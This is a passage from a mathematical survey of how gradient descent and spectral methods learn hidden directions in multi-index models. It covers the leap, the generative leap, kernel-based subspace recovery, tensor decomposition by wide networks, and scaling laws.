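The algorithm does not need the link, but it needs p* because the activation must contain no Hermite terms of low degree. This condition explains why two steps on the same batch may not be enough for p* ≥ 3. Averaging over nearly perpendicular copies divides the mean square of the noise from a degree-j term in the gradient by about d^(j/2). Terms of degree below p* − 1 carry no signal, and averaging reduces their noise less than it reduces the noise of the useful term. Reusing a batch creates products of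 derivatives, such as σ′σ″, which generally contain these low-degree terms. For p* of 1 or 2 the condition excludes nothing, and Chen and colleagues recover Lee and colleagues' near-linear rate for polynomials by combining their perturbations with two steps per batch.

### Reusing the whole data set

Kovačević and colleagues object to crediting these gains to reuse. Two steps on one example are equivalent to a single step with a modified loss, so one-pass SGD with that loss would gain just as much. The modified loss cannot help with the link z², because no transformation of the labels brings its exponent below 2. If reuse still lowers the sample requirement for z², the gain must come from something else. That gain can only be small, because one-pass SGD needs d log d examples and d are necessary.

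They first proved a negative result for gradient flow on the sphere with the correlation loss and the whole data set, using the link z² for both the labels and the neuron. When n is much smaller than d log d, the final overlap with w tends to zero. Gradient flow here is the power method on (2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ, so it ends at that matrix's leading eigenvector. The expected matrix has eigenvalue 6 along w and 2 in every other direction. But as in the eigenvector method with raw labels, a single large label can outweigh the signal. The largest one contributes about 4(d/n)·log n, which exceeds 6 when n is well below d log d, and the leading eigenvector then no longer points towards w. Reusing the data does not help, because the same few examples dominate at every step.

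Kovačević and colleagues removed the problem by replacing z², in both the labels and the neuron, with a truncated link that equals z² for moderate z and levels off for large z. The exponent is still 2, so one-pass SGD with the usual step sizes of at most about 1/d still needs d log d examples. Full-batch gradient flow reaches weak recovery with a number of examples proportional to d, and its final overlap approaches 1 as n/d and the truncation level grow.

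With a truncated neuron, the matrix in the power method changes as u moves, because truncation drops examples with large |u·x|. Kovačević and colleagues showed that, for all u at once, the matrix's two largest eigenvalues still stay close to 6 and 2, and its leading eigenvector stays close to w or −w. Gradient flow can stop only at an eigenvector of the current matrix. Every stopping point other than the leading eigenvector is unstable, and gradient flow from a random start avoids these points with probability one.

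This argument gives no running time, because its error in controlling the matrix is about √d times larger than the overlap at a random start, too large to determine how quickly the overlap begins to grow. To bound the time, Kovačević and colleagues turned to ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, without rescaling, starting from weights of length d^(−15). While the weights are this small, the neuron's truncation has no effect and its output is negligible compared with the labels. Each step then multiplies the component along w by about 1 + 6η and the perpendicular part by about 1 + 2η, so the weights turn towards w long before they are large enough for the truncation to matter.

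In the simulations, the step size was about 0.0016 and the weights started at length 1/d². At d = 1,000, these growth factors imply that the part of the weights along w overtakes the rest after about 540 steps and reaches length one after roughly 1,800. Both step counts are proportional to log d, and the simulations showed the same growth with d. Once the weights are close to w, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Gradient descent therefore recovers w exactly from a fixed number of examples per dimension, which the gradient-flow theorem does not guarantee.

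The gain over one-pass SGD is a factor of log d, which is only about 7 at d = 1,000. The squared-error theorem requires n to be at least a constant times M⁴·d, where M is the largest label. With M = 8, as in the simulations, M⁴ is 4,096, so the theorem does not establish a saving at any realistic dimension. The simulations are more encouraging. With the correlation loss, the n/d needed for z² grew in proportion to log d. For the truncated link, the overlap at a given n/d was nearly the same at every dimension, except when n/d was small. Gradient descent on the squared error succeeded with ten examples per dimension. It is an open question whether reusing the whole data set gives a larger gain for links with higher exponents.

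## How are several hidden directions learned?

With several hidden directions, a learner can use the ones it has already found to find the others. Take three perpendicular directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the signs of the projections on them, and let the label be

y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃.

The average of y·He₃(x) contains all three directions at once, but extracting them from this third-order tensor takes about d^(3/2) examples, or 32,000 for d = 1,000. Going one step at a time takes only a multiple of d:

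1. Average y·x. The product s₁s₂s₃ contributes nothing, so the expected value is 0.80·w₁.
2. Multiply each label by the sign of the projection on the estimate of w₁. Where that sign is right, the new label is 1 + s₂s₃.
3. Average the new labels times xxᵀ − I. If all the signs are right, the expected value is 0.64·(w₂w₃ᵀ + w₃w₂ᵀ), and its two eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the plane of w₂ and w₃.

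If the label were s₁s₂s₃ alone, step 1 would return only noise, and the learner would again need the third-order tensor. Adding the term s₁ therefore makes the problem easier. Throughout, the number of directions r stays fixed as d grows.

### Staircases and the leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this observation into a measure of difficulty. They consider inputs whose coordinates are either Gaussian or random signs. With random signs, the target is a sum of products of a few hidden coordinates z₁, …, z_r. Each ordering of these products has a largest number of new variables added by a single product, and the *leap* is the smallest such number over all orderings. Targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, which add one variable at a time, have leap 1 and are known as *staircase functions*.

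With Gaussian inputs, the target is written as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials, and each new variable in a product counts as many times as its degree. A single term He_k(z₁) has leap k, which is its information exponent. The target He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂) + He₂(z₃) + He₃(z₁)He₈(z₃) has leap 2, because each of the first three terms adds one variable of degree 2 and the degree-11 product adds no new variable.

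Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD on a fully connected network learns a target in about d^(leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1 or 2, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the conjectured rates for three targets with random-sign inputs. Kernel methods cannot learn in stages, and need about d⁶ examples for all three targets.

| Target | Leap | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|
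| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | d⁵ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | d² |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | d |

The conjecture allows exceptions for special values of the coefficients. With Gaussian inputs, the target y = a·z₁ + b·z₂ + z₁z₂ shows how they arise. It has leap 1 by the count above, but the average of y·x gives only one direction, along a·w₁ + b·w₂. Let u be the input's projection on this direction and v its projection on the perpendicular direction in the same plane. Written in terms of u and v, z₁z₂ contains a term proportional to (a² − b²)·uv. If a and b differ in size, a learner who knows u can find v from a first-order average. If a = b, that term vanishes, v appears only as v², and finding it takes a second-order average.

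The count depends on the choice of axes, but a Gaussian input has no preferred axes. Defining the leap through whole subspaces avoids this dependence. The exponent at each step is then the lowest degree at which the label correlates with the remaining projections, given those already found. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a definition of this kind has no exceptions for Gaussian inputs.

### From saddle to saddle

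During training, the steps appear as plateaus in the loss. Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons by one-pass SGD with d = 100. The target was a sum of four products of random signs, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 hidden variables respectively. The loss fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The network learned the first variable in about d SGD steps. The next two products each add four variables and each took about d³ steps, and the last adds five and took about d⁴. On each plateau, the network has fitted the products it can already express, and the gradient towards the missing variables is close to zero. Such a point is a saddle, and theorists call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

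The theorem covers less than the experiments. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network and nested products, in which each product contains the previous one. Abbe and colleagues train the hidden weights first, with tiny fixed output weights. The network's output is then too small to fit the target along the directions already learned, so the gradient keeps pushing the weights in those directions, and they could grow without limit. Abbe and colleagues therefore cap the coordinates of each weight vector. Because the cap applies to each coordinate separately, the hidden directions have to be input coordinates rather than arbitrary directions. The experiments needed neither the separate training of the hidden weights nor the cap.

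A network can also find the directions without fitting the target well. When the target was z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, with Gaussian inputs and d = 50, a two-layer network of width 1,000 quickly aligned with the three coordinates but then struggled to fit the products. A five-layer network fitted them better and faster.

*On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow* (Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien, 2023) proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for general links, though for a more idealised algorithm. The algorithm follows gradient flow on the expected loss, with no sampling noise, and refits the link perfectly whenever the directions move.

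With several directions, the overlap is a matrix of inner products between the learned directions and the true ones. Choosing suitable axes in both subspaces makes this matrix diagonal, with entries λ₁, …, λ_r between 0 and 1. After refitting, the loss is a constant minus a sum of terms of the form

c²·λ₁^(2k₁)·…·λ_r^(2k_r),

where c is the coefficient of one Hermite product of degrees k₁, …, k_r in the true link. No term has a negative sign in front, and Bietti and colleagues proved that this loss has no bad local minima. For a typical link, every saddle has each λ equal to 0 or 1, which means that the learner has found part of the hidden subspace exactly and nothing of the rest. Gradient flow from a random start passes close to at most r of these saddles. It leaves each one after a time of about d^(s−1), where s is the exponent of the next step.

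Refitting the link slows the flow. For one direction with exponent p, the best link for a guess with overlap m is the true link multiplied by m^p. The correlation with the labels is therefore proportional to m^(2p) instead of m^p, and the time to leave the equator is about d^(p−1) instead of d^(p/2−1). For p = 3 and d = 1,000, these times are about a million and 32. They are running times for a noiseless flow, not sample counts. For a version with finite data, Bietti and colleagues estimate informally that about d^s examples keep the gradient accurate during the search.

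Even when the link is known, keeping it fixed can make gradient flow fail if there is more than one direction. With a single direction, the flow succeeds from at least half of random starts, but Bietti and colleagues constructed links for several directions where it ends in a bad local optimum with high probability. A fixed link can be misaligned within the subspace when there are several directions. The squares c² then become products of coefficients measured along two different sets of axes, and some of these products can be negative. Something similar happens to a single neuron with the wrong link.

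### The generative leap

The leap describes learners that use the label as it is. For y = s₁ + s₁s₂s₃, squaring the label gives 2 + 2s₂s₃, which reveals the plane of w₂ and w₃ without any knowledge of w₁. In other models no transformation can replace the steps. Take

y = z₁² + z₂² + sign(z₁z₂z₃).

A second-order average of transformed labels gives the plane of w₁ and w₂, because large labels come from large values of z₁² + z₂². This average gives no information about w₃. Whatever the label, z₁ and z₂ are equally likely to be positive or negative, so z₃ is too. Once the learner knows z₁ and z₂, the label determines the sign of z₃, and a first-order average is enough to find w₃.

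In *The Generative Leap*, Damian and colleagues define an exponent that accounts for both label transformations and learning in steps. Let S be the part of the hidden subspace found so far. The exponent of the next step is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which some degree-k Hermite product of the remaining projections has a non-zero average given the label and the projections on S. The learner adds all the directions that appear in these averages to S and repeats. The *generative leap* k* is the largest exponent over these steps, and no other order of steps has a smaller maximum. It equals the generative exponent when r = 1 and is 2 in the example above. It is never larger than the leap of the untransformed labels.

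Damian and colleagues proved that about d^(k*/2) examples are enough to recover the hidden subspace, or about d if k* is 1 or 2. This number matches their lower bound for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data.

### Why the single-direction estimators fail

The partial trace reaches the rate d^(k/2) for one hidden direction, but with several it can return only noise. Let y = s₁s₂s₃, where sᵢ is the sign of xᵢ and the hidden directions lie along the first three coordinates. The expected value of y·He₃(x) has the entry 0.51 in the six positions whose indices are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and 0 everywhere else. The partial trace sums only entries with a repeated index, which are all zero. Transforming the labels does not help, because any function of a two-valued label is the same label up to scale and shift.

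Unfolding keeps the signal. If A is the unfolded expected tensor, AAᵀ is 0.52 times the identity on the hidden subspace, and zero elsewhere. The trouble is the noise. Let φ(x) be the Hermite tensor of one example, reshaped into d rows and d^(k−1) columns. The unfolding estimate is then

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j y_i y_j·φ(x_i)φ(x_j)ᵀ.

The terms with i = j pair an example with itself. Each contains φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, which is roughly d^(k−1)·xxᵀ because x has length about √d. Together these terms add about d^(k−1)/n times the sample average of xxᵀ. The identity part of that average raises all eigenvalues equally and does no harm, as in tensor PCA. But the average deviates from the identity by about √(d/n), which leaves noise of size d^(k−1/2)/n^(3/2). This noise drops below the signal only when n exceeds d^((2k−1)/3). For d = 1,000, this is 100,000 examples instead of 32,000 when k = 3, and 10 million instead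 of one million when k = 4.

Summing only over pairs of different examples removes these terms. The expected signal stays the same because two different examples are independent. For the remaining pairs, φ(x_i)φ(x_j)ᵀ is roughly (x_i·x_j)^(k−1)·x_i x_jᵀ, and x_i·x_j is about √d with a random sign. Each entry of the sum therefore has noise of about d^((k−1)/2)/n, so the d × d noise matrix has eigenvalues of about d^(k/2)/n. These are smaller than the signal once n exceeds d^(k/2).

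### Learning without knowing the link

One label transformation may reveal only some of the directions at a given step, while another reveals the rest. A learner could compute a separate matrix for each transformation T₁, …, T_M and add them up. The labels then enter the sum only through

T₁(y_i)T₁(y_j) + … + T_M(y_i)T_M(y_j).

Damian and colleagues replace this expression with a *kernel* K(y_i, y_j), a function that measures how similar two labels are, such as e^(−(y_i − y_j)²/2). Such a kernel corresponds to an infinite family of transformations, rich enough that the expected matrix contains every direction of the next step. The learner does not need to know the link or choose a transformation.

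The full algorithm repeats three operations, with fresh examples each time:

1. Sum φ(x_i)φ(x_j)ᵀ·K over all pairs of different examples.
2. Add the leading eigenvectors of this matrix to the subspace S.
3. Extend each label to include the projections of x on S, so that in the next round K compares both labels and projections.

No round requires fitting a function. An error of ε in S changes the next matrix by at most a multiple of ε, so errors do not grow out of control. The algorithm reaches an error of ε with about d^(k*/2)/ε + d/ε² examples, times a constant that depends on the model. The learner can find the degree k for each round by starting at 1 and increasing it until some eigenvalues are clearly separated from the rest.

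### Which models have a small generative leap?

Damian and colleagues calculated the generative leap for several families with noiseless labels.

| Label | Generative leap | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of r signs, r ≥ 2 | r | d^(r/2) |
| Staircase of signs | 1 | d |
| Any polynomial | at most 2 | d |
| Intersection of half-spaces | at most 2 | d |
| ReLU network of any depth, with biases | at most 2 | d |

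An intersection of half-spaces is a region bounded by flat faces, and the label indicates whether the input lies inside it. Bruna and Hsu explain that a second-order average works when the region is symmetric about the origin because inputs inside it are less spread out along the hidden directions than along the others, as with the label that is 1 when z lies between −1 and 1. For ReLU networks, earlier results that used a number of examples proportional to d applied only when all biases were zero.

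Parities are the only entry with a large leap, and that leap depends on the hidden directions being exactly perpendicular. Suppose w₂ and w₃ have a small overlap ρ, while w₁ stays perpendicular to both. Then s₂ and s₃ are equal slightly more often than not, and the average of s₁s₂s₃·x is about 0.51ρ·w₁ instead of zero. The learner finds w₁ from this average and then the other two from a matrix, so the generative leap drops from 3 to 2.

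This example illustrates Damian and colleagues' result that almost every linear change of the inputs lowers the exponent of a noiseless model to 2 or less. In the proof, the relevant averages are analytic functions of the matrix that describes the change, so each is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero.

Nearby models can still take many examples to learn in practice. With ρ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the average of y·x needs about 390,000 examples before its signal vector is as long as its noise vector. Ignoring constants, the third-order method needs 32,000, so the method with the higher exponent may be the better choice at this dimension.

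### Constants that grow with r

The constant in front of d^(k*/2) can also grow quickly with the number of directions. Damian and colleagues extend the earlier example to

y = z₁² + … + z_(r−1)² + sign(z₁z₂⋯z_r).

About r·d examples are enough to find the subspace spanned by the first r − 1 directions, since the sum of squares is the squared length of the projection onto it. But this length is the same for every choice of axes in that subspace, and the learner needs the correct axes to cancel the signs of z₁, …, z_(r−1) and find w_r. Damian and colleagues think finding these axes takes a number of samples exponential in r. They conjecture that the whole task needs at least about d·e^r examples, although the generative leap is only 2.

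Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-Index Models*, give explicit bounds in r and also allow *adversarial label noise*, in which an opponent can corrupt the labels in any pattern as long as the total damage is limited. Their exponent m is the degree of the moments needed to make progress from any partial subspace. Damian and colleagues believe that it equals the generative leap. With prediction error ε, the cost of the algorithm is

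d^(O(m))·2^(poly(r/ε)),

where O(m) means at most a constant times m and poly means some polynomial. When the labels follow the model or have only independent noise, the second factor improves to 2^(poly(r))·(1/ε)^(O(r)). They also proved that algorithms based on noisy averages cannot avoid a cost of d to a power proportional to m.

The exponent of d is less precise here than in d^(k*/2), but the guarantee covers prediction as well as subspace recovery. The result applies, for example, to ReLU networks without biases whose output changes at a bounded rate. For these networks, the complexity is polynomial in d and does not depend on network size, whereas in earlier work it grew exponentially with size.

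### Training a network on several directions

Kernel sums and subspace conditioning look little like neural network training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, show that gradient descent on a two-layer network can also recover the whole hidden subspace from nearly d examples, in a running time of nearly d². They train in two stages:

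1. **Hidden weights.** The weights start out tiny, and neurons come in pairs with opposite output weights, so the network's initial output is zero. Gradient descent then takes T steps on the full data set, with weight decay strong enough to cancel the old weights at each step.
2. **Output weights.** The biases get new random values, and gradient descent fits the output weights on a second data set.

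While the weights are small, each step in the first stage multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the matrix

(1/n) Σ ℓ′(0, y_i)·x_i x_iᵀ,

up to a factor. Here ℓ′(0, y) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, at output zero. Each neuron thus performs power iteration on a matrix of transformed labels, and the loss function determines the transformation.

The number of steps T can be neither too small nor too large. When the expected matrix is scaled to have a largest eigenvalue of 1, its smallest eigenvalue on the hidden subspace is 1/κ. After T steps, the weakest hidden direction has strength κ^(−T)/√d in a typical neuron, and the noise has strength (d/n)^(T/2). The signal is stronger than the noise if the number of examples n exceeds κ²·d^(1+1/T), so one step needs about d² examples and further steps reduce this. But power iteration also turns every neuron towards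 the strongest direction, so n must exceed about T²·κ^(2T)·d·log d to keep the weakest direction detectable.

For d = 1,000 and κ = 2, ignoring constants, the two requirements add up to about 4 million examples for one step, 570,000 for two and 4 million again for three. As d grows, the best T is about √(log d/log κ), and the number of examples is

d^(1 + 2√(log κ/log d)),

times logarithmic factors. The exponent tends to 1, but slowly. With κ = 2, the number of examples exceeds d by a factor of about 80 at d = 1,000 and 490 at d = 1,000,000, before counting the logarithms.

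The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a polynomial link. Its main restriction is that the expected matrix must have rank r, so a single transformation of the labels must reveal every hidden direction in a second-order average. This excludes models in which the learner must find some directions before others, like the example with z₁² + z₂². Zhang and colleagues do not know whether networks can learn such models equally well.

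The rank condition depends on the loss. With squared error, ℓ′(0, y) is proportional to y, so the labels are not transformed. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, clips large labels. Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses on the sum of He₄(z₁) and He₄(z₂), for which the matrix of untransformed labels has mean zero. They trained four neurons in dimensions 200, 300 and 500. With squared error, the neurons stayed nearly perpendicular to both hidden directions even at 80 examples per dimension. With the Huber loss, at least one neuron aligned with a hidden direction in each of the three settings when there were about 20 or more examples per dimension. They recorded only the best match between any neuron and either direction, so the experiment does not test whether the network found both.

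## Does training a wide network perform a tensor decomposition?

When the hidden directions are perpendicular, training a wide two-layer network does perform a kind of tensor decomposition, provided that the neurons move far from their starting points. Take the target

f(x) = Σ_j a_j·σ(w_j·x),

with r perpendicular directions w_j and positive strengths a_j. The trained network has N neurons with unit weight vectors u_i and output weights α_i. By Ge, Lee and Ma's formula, the expected squared loss compares the tensors Σ_j a_j·w_j^{⊗k} and Σ_i α_i·u_i^{⊗k} at every Hermite degree k. For k ≥ 1 their squared distance expands to

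Σ_j a_j² − 2 Σ_{i,j} a_j·α_i·(u_i·w_j)^k + Σ_{i,l} α_i·α_l·(u_i·u_l)^k,

because different hidden directions have inner product zero. The terms with u_i·w_j pull neurons towards hidden directions. The terms with u_i·u_l push neurons away from each other, which keeps them from all settling on the same direction. Most of the results below assume an even activation such as |z|, so that only even k occur and w and −w count as the same direction.

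### Neurons that barely move

A very wide network can fit its data while every weight stays close to its random starting value, which is called *lazy training*. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) works out how many components lazy training requires for the tensor problem alone, in which N components u_i^{⊗k} must add up to a given order-k tensor.

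If each u_i moves by a small vector δ_i, the fitted tensor changes, to first order, by a sum of terms u_i⊗…⊗u_i⊗δ_i, averaged over the orderings of the indices. The δ_i have dN entries in total, so the possible changes span at most dN dimensions of a space that has about d^k/k!. A random rank-one tensor is spread evenly over this space on average, so a lazy model misses, on average, at least a fraction 1 − dN·k!/d^k of its squared norm. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, a model with 100,000 components misses at least 40% of the squared norm of w⊗w⊗w on average, although w has only 1,000 entries. In general, lazy training needs on the order of d^(k−1) components, even when the target has rank one.

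Components that move far face problems that matrix factorisation does not have. If they start small, they sit near a very flat saddle at zero. Wang and colleagues remove this saddle by dividing u^{⊗k} by |u|^(k−2), so that a component contributes in proportion to its squared length. There are also bad local minima. Suppose all trained components have merged into e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁, while the target is e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ minus e₂⊗e₂⊗e₁ and its reorderings. Turning a component towards e₂ adds a positive multiple of e₂⊗e₂⊗e₁, which has a negative coefficient in the target, so the loss rises.

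Their variant of gradient descent escapes by regularly restarting the shortest component in a random direction. This works because the gradient builds up the fit almost entirely inside the r-dimensional subspace that the true vectors span. Inside that subspace, a restarted component has a correlation of about r^(−k/2) with the part still missing, and it then grows exponentially until the loss falls. In the full space, the correlation would be only about d^(−k/2). For r = 5, k = 3 and d = 1,000, the two correlations are about 0.09 and 0.00003.

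The method needs about r^(2.5k)·log d components, times a factor that depends on the accuracy. This number grows slowly with d but quickly with r. For r = 5 and k = 3, r^(2.5k) is about 175,000. Even without the other factors, that is slightly more than the 167,000 components given by the dimension count for lazy training at d = 1,000, so the method saves components only at larger d. Spectral algorithms need only about r^(k−1) components, or 25 here. However, the theorem doesn't require the true vectors to be perpendicular or even linearly independent.

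### One component at a time

*Deflation* is a standard way to decompose a tensor with perpendicular components. It finds the best rank-one approximation, subtracts it, and repeats on the remainder. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, found that gradient flow does much the same without an explicit subtraction step. They fitted an order-4 tensor in dimension 10 with five components, each 1.2 times as strong as the next. The model had 50 components, each starting at length 10⁻¹⁵. The loss fell in steps separated by plateaus, and the model learned the strongest components first.

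Let m_j be the overlap of one trained component with w_j. While the fit as a whole is still negligible, their equations imply

m_j′ = 4·m_j·(a_j·m_j² − S), where S = Σ_l a_l·m_l⁴,

and the squared length of the component grows at the rate 4S. The overlap with the largest a_j·m_j² grows fastest and eventually wins, as in power iteration on the same tensor.

With few hidden directions and small overlaps, S is negligible. If we absorb the factor 4 into the unit of time, what remains is

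m′ = a·m³, with the solution 1/m² = 1/m₀² − 2at.

Suppose the overlap starts at m₀ = 0.1, roughly what the best of 1,000 random neurons has with a given direction when d = 1,000. Then 1/m² starts at 100 and falls by 2a per unit of time, so the overlap escapes at time 50/a.

| Time | Overlap, a = 1 | Overlap, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 50 | escaped | 0.14 |
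| 96 | escaped | 0.50 |
| 100 | escaped | escaped |

The stronger component spends half its time getting from 0.10 to 0.14 and the last 4% getting from 0.5 to the end. When it escapes, the weaker one has hardly moved. (The equation stops being accurate once m is large, and the true overlap levels off at 1.)

A component's length grows quickly only once its direction is aligned. At an overlap of 0.1, S is about 0.0001·a, compared with a after alignment, so the length grows 10,000 times more slowly. The component therefore contributes almost nothing to the fit until it points the right way. Once it has fitted its direction, that direction no longer attracts other components. A neuron that started with an overlap of 0.09 with the strong direction has reached only 0.21 at time 50. Soon afterwards the pull vanishes, and the neuron can align with a weaker direction.

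To prove this, Ge and colleagues had to modify gradient flow in two ways. Partway through each stage, they restart the components that are still short, which makes the stages nearly independent. They also add a small penalty on the squared lengths. Without the penalty, components that share a fitted direction w_j can drift away from it. For example, if two of them deviate from w_j on opposite sides, the shorter one can turn further away because this improves the average. The penalty leaves each direction slightly underfitted, and the remainder keeps pulling the components back.

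With these changes, a number of components polynomial in d is enough to fit any tensor with perpendicular components to almost any accuracy. The theorem takes the exact tensor as input, so it gives no bound on the number of samples needed. When the components are not perpendicular, training can depart from greedy deflation. Ge and colleagues observed two large trained components that pointed the same way and then split towards different directions, which would never happen in greedy deflation. Requiring perpendicular directions also limits r to at most d, far below the widths at which Mondelli and Montanari expect recovering the neurons to become intractable.

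### Greedy learning in matrices

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) had earlier found a similar result for matrices in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They showed that, under some assumptions, fitting a matrix by a product of two factors with gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start is equivalent to *greedy low-rank learning*, which finds the best fit of rank 1, then allows rank 2, and so on. This disproved a conjecture that gradient flow picks the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

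An infinitesimally small start matters more for matrices than for tensors. The simplified equation for a matrix is m′ = a·m, so each component grows exponentially. From m = 0.1, a component with a = 1 reaches 1 at time 2.3, when one with a = 0.5 has reached only 0.32. If both start at 0.01, the weaker one is at 0.1 when the stronger one reaches 1. In general, its value at that moment is the square root of the starting value. With a smaller start, the weaker component grows by a larger factor in that time, but its value at the end still goes to zero as the start shrinks. In the cubic equation, the weaker component has grown by a factor of only 1.4 when the stronger one escapes, whatever the starting value. Li and colleagues also found that with three or more factors, the match to greedy learning depends much less on the size of the start. This fits the calculation, since each component's relative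 growth rate then rises with its size.

### Quadratic terms find the subspace, higher terms the directions

Most links have terms of several degrees, and terms of different degrees can help with different parts of the learning. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2024) studies links with no degree-1 term, a degree-2 term, and further terms from some degree L ≥ 3 upwards. The hidden directions are perpendicular and equally strong. If the link had only the terms from degree L upwards, earlier guarantees for one-pass SGD would require about r·d^(L−1) examples. With the quadratic term as well, about d·r^(L−1) are enough. For d = 1,000, r = 10 and L = 4, that is one million examples instead of ten billion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

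They train N neurons, slightly more than r, on the correlation loss with fixed output weights. Each neuron goes through two stages:

1. **Finding the subspace.** The quadratic term multiplies all coordinates of u inside the hidden subspace by the same factor. The squared length of the part inside, relative to the part outside, grows exponentially from about r/d to a constant. This takes a time of about ¼·log(d/r) under gradient flow. The ratios between the coordinates inside the subspace hardly change, so a neuron that started slightly closer to w₁ than to the other directions keeps that lead.
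2. **Choosing a direction.** The terms from degree L upwards amplify the lead until the neuron points along one w_j. The squared overlap starts at about 1/r instead of 1/d, so this takes a time of about r^(L/2−1) and permits a much larger step size.

The count d·r^(L−1) comes from the second stage and equals the time r^(L/2−1) divided by a step size of about 1/(d·r^(L/2)). The factor d remains because the gradient noise still has d coordinates. After both stages, ridge regression on fresh data fits the output weights.

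The information exponent here is 2, which by itself guarantees only recovery of the subspace. The leap doesn't reflect the second stage either, because that stage adds no new directions. For a target of this form, finding the separate directions is useful because the remaining problem is to fit a curve in one variable.

The argument requires the hidden directions to have equal strengths. If one direction were stronger, the quadratic term under the correlation loss would turn every neuron towards it, as in power iteration on a matrix. Ren and Lee leave unequal strengths and directions that are far from perpendicular as open problems.

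### Starting from weights of ordinary size

In all of these analyses, neurons do not interact while they align with the hidden directions, because the network's output is either negligible during that phase or absent from the loss. Practitioners usually start with larger weights, so the output affects training from the first step. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) analyses this case for r perpendicular directions of strength 1. Each neuron's weight vector u starts with length about 1, and the network's output is the average of |u|²·σ(u·x/|u|) over neurons. Training is gradient flow with weight decay on the squared loss over a fixed data set.

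The loss still falls in steps that follow the Hermite degrees. The degree-0 tensor is a number, the average squared length of the neurons, which Zhou and colleagues call the mass. It starts near 1 and has to reach r.

| Degree | What the network fits | Time, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the mean of the labels | 1/r |
| 2 | the hidden subspace | 1 |
| 4 and above | the separate directions | r |

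After the first step the total mass can hardly change, so one part of the network can grow only if another shrinks. In simplified form, let p be the mass in the favoured part, scaled so that its target is 1, and q the mass in its competitor. Then

p′ = p·(c + κ(1 − p)) and q′ = q·c,

where c is a common growth rate that depends on the total mass, and κ is the advantage that the current Hermite degree gives to p. The ratio q/p shrinks at the rate κ(1 − p). In the step for degree 2, mass moves from irrelevant directions into the hidden subspace. In the last step, it moves from neurons that are spread out over the subspace to the few that line up with one w_j.

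Weight decay speeds up this transfer by holding p slightly below 1, so the advantage κ(1 − p) never vanishes and the competitor q decays exponentially. Without weight decay, q falls only as 1/t.

With r directions of equal strength, none is learned earlier for being larger, so this is a decomposition by degree rather than deflation. The last stage still resembles the cubic equation because neurons with the best starting overlap within the subspace align first.

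The theorem is far from practice. It requires at least d³ neurons, slightly more than d³ examples and a brief change in the step size of some neurons. It also requires r to lie between roughly log²d and log³d, and further logarithmic factors leave this range empty at any realistic dimension. The simulation is better evidence that the stages occur. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary gradient descent with d = 100, r = 20, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, and saw the same order of steps and the same transfers of mass.

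### Many jumps make a smooth curve

Sharp steps seem to conflict with how large networks train. Their loss usually falls smoothly, as a power of the amount of data, computing time or parameters, a pattern known as a *neural scaling law*. One proposed explanation is that a large task consists of many small ones, which the network learns abruptly but at different times.

Two works from 2025 turn this idea into theorems by giving the hidden directions unequal strengths, a_j = j^(−β). In Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, the activation is z² − 1. In Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, it is an even function with information exponent p above 2. In both cases, gradient flow learns direction j at a time proportional to 1/a_j, which is j^β. By the expansion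 at the start of this section, learning it removes a_j² from the loss. At time t the directions beyond j = t^(1/β) are still missing, so for β > 1/2 the loss is about

Σ_{j > t^(1/β)} j^(−2β) ≈ t^(−(2β−1)/β)/(2β − 1).

With β = 1 the jumps have sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The tenth jump removes about 10% of the remaining loss and the hundredth about 1%, so the curve soon looks smooth.

A network with N neurons can learn only about N directions, which leaves a loss of about N^(−(2β−1)). One-pass SGD also needs a step size proportional to the strength of the weakest direction to be learned, to keep the sampling noise below the signal. Learning direction j then takes a number of examples proportional to 1/a_j² instead of 1/a_j. The table shows the factor by which the loss falls when each resource increases tenfold, as long as that resource is the bottleneck.

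| Resource | Loss falls as | β = 1 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time t at a fixed step size | t^(−(2β−1)/β) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Examples n, with the best step size for n | n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Neurons N | N^(−(2β−1)) | 10 | 4.0 |
| Computation N·t at the best N | (N·t)^(−(2β−1)/(1+β)) | 3.2 | 2.2 |

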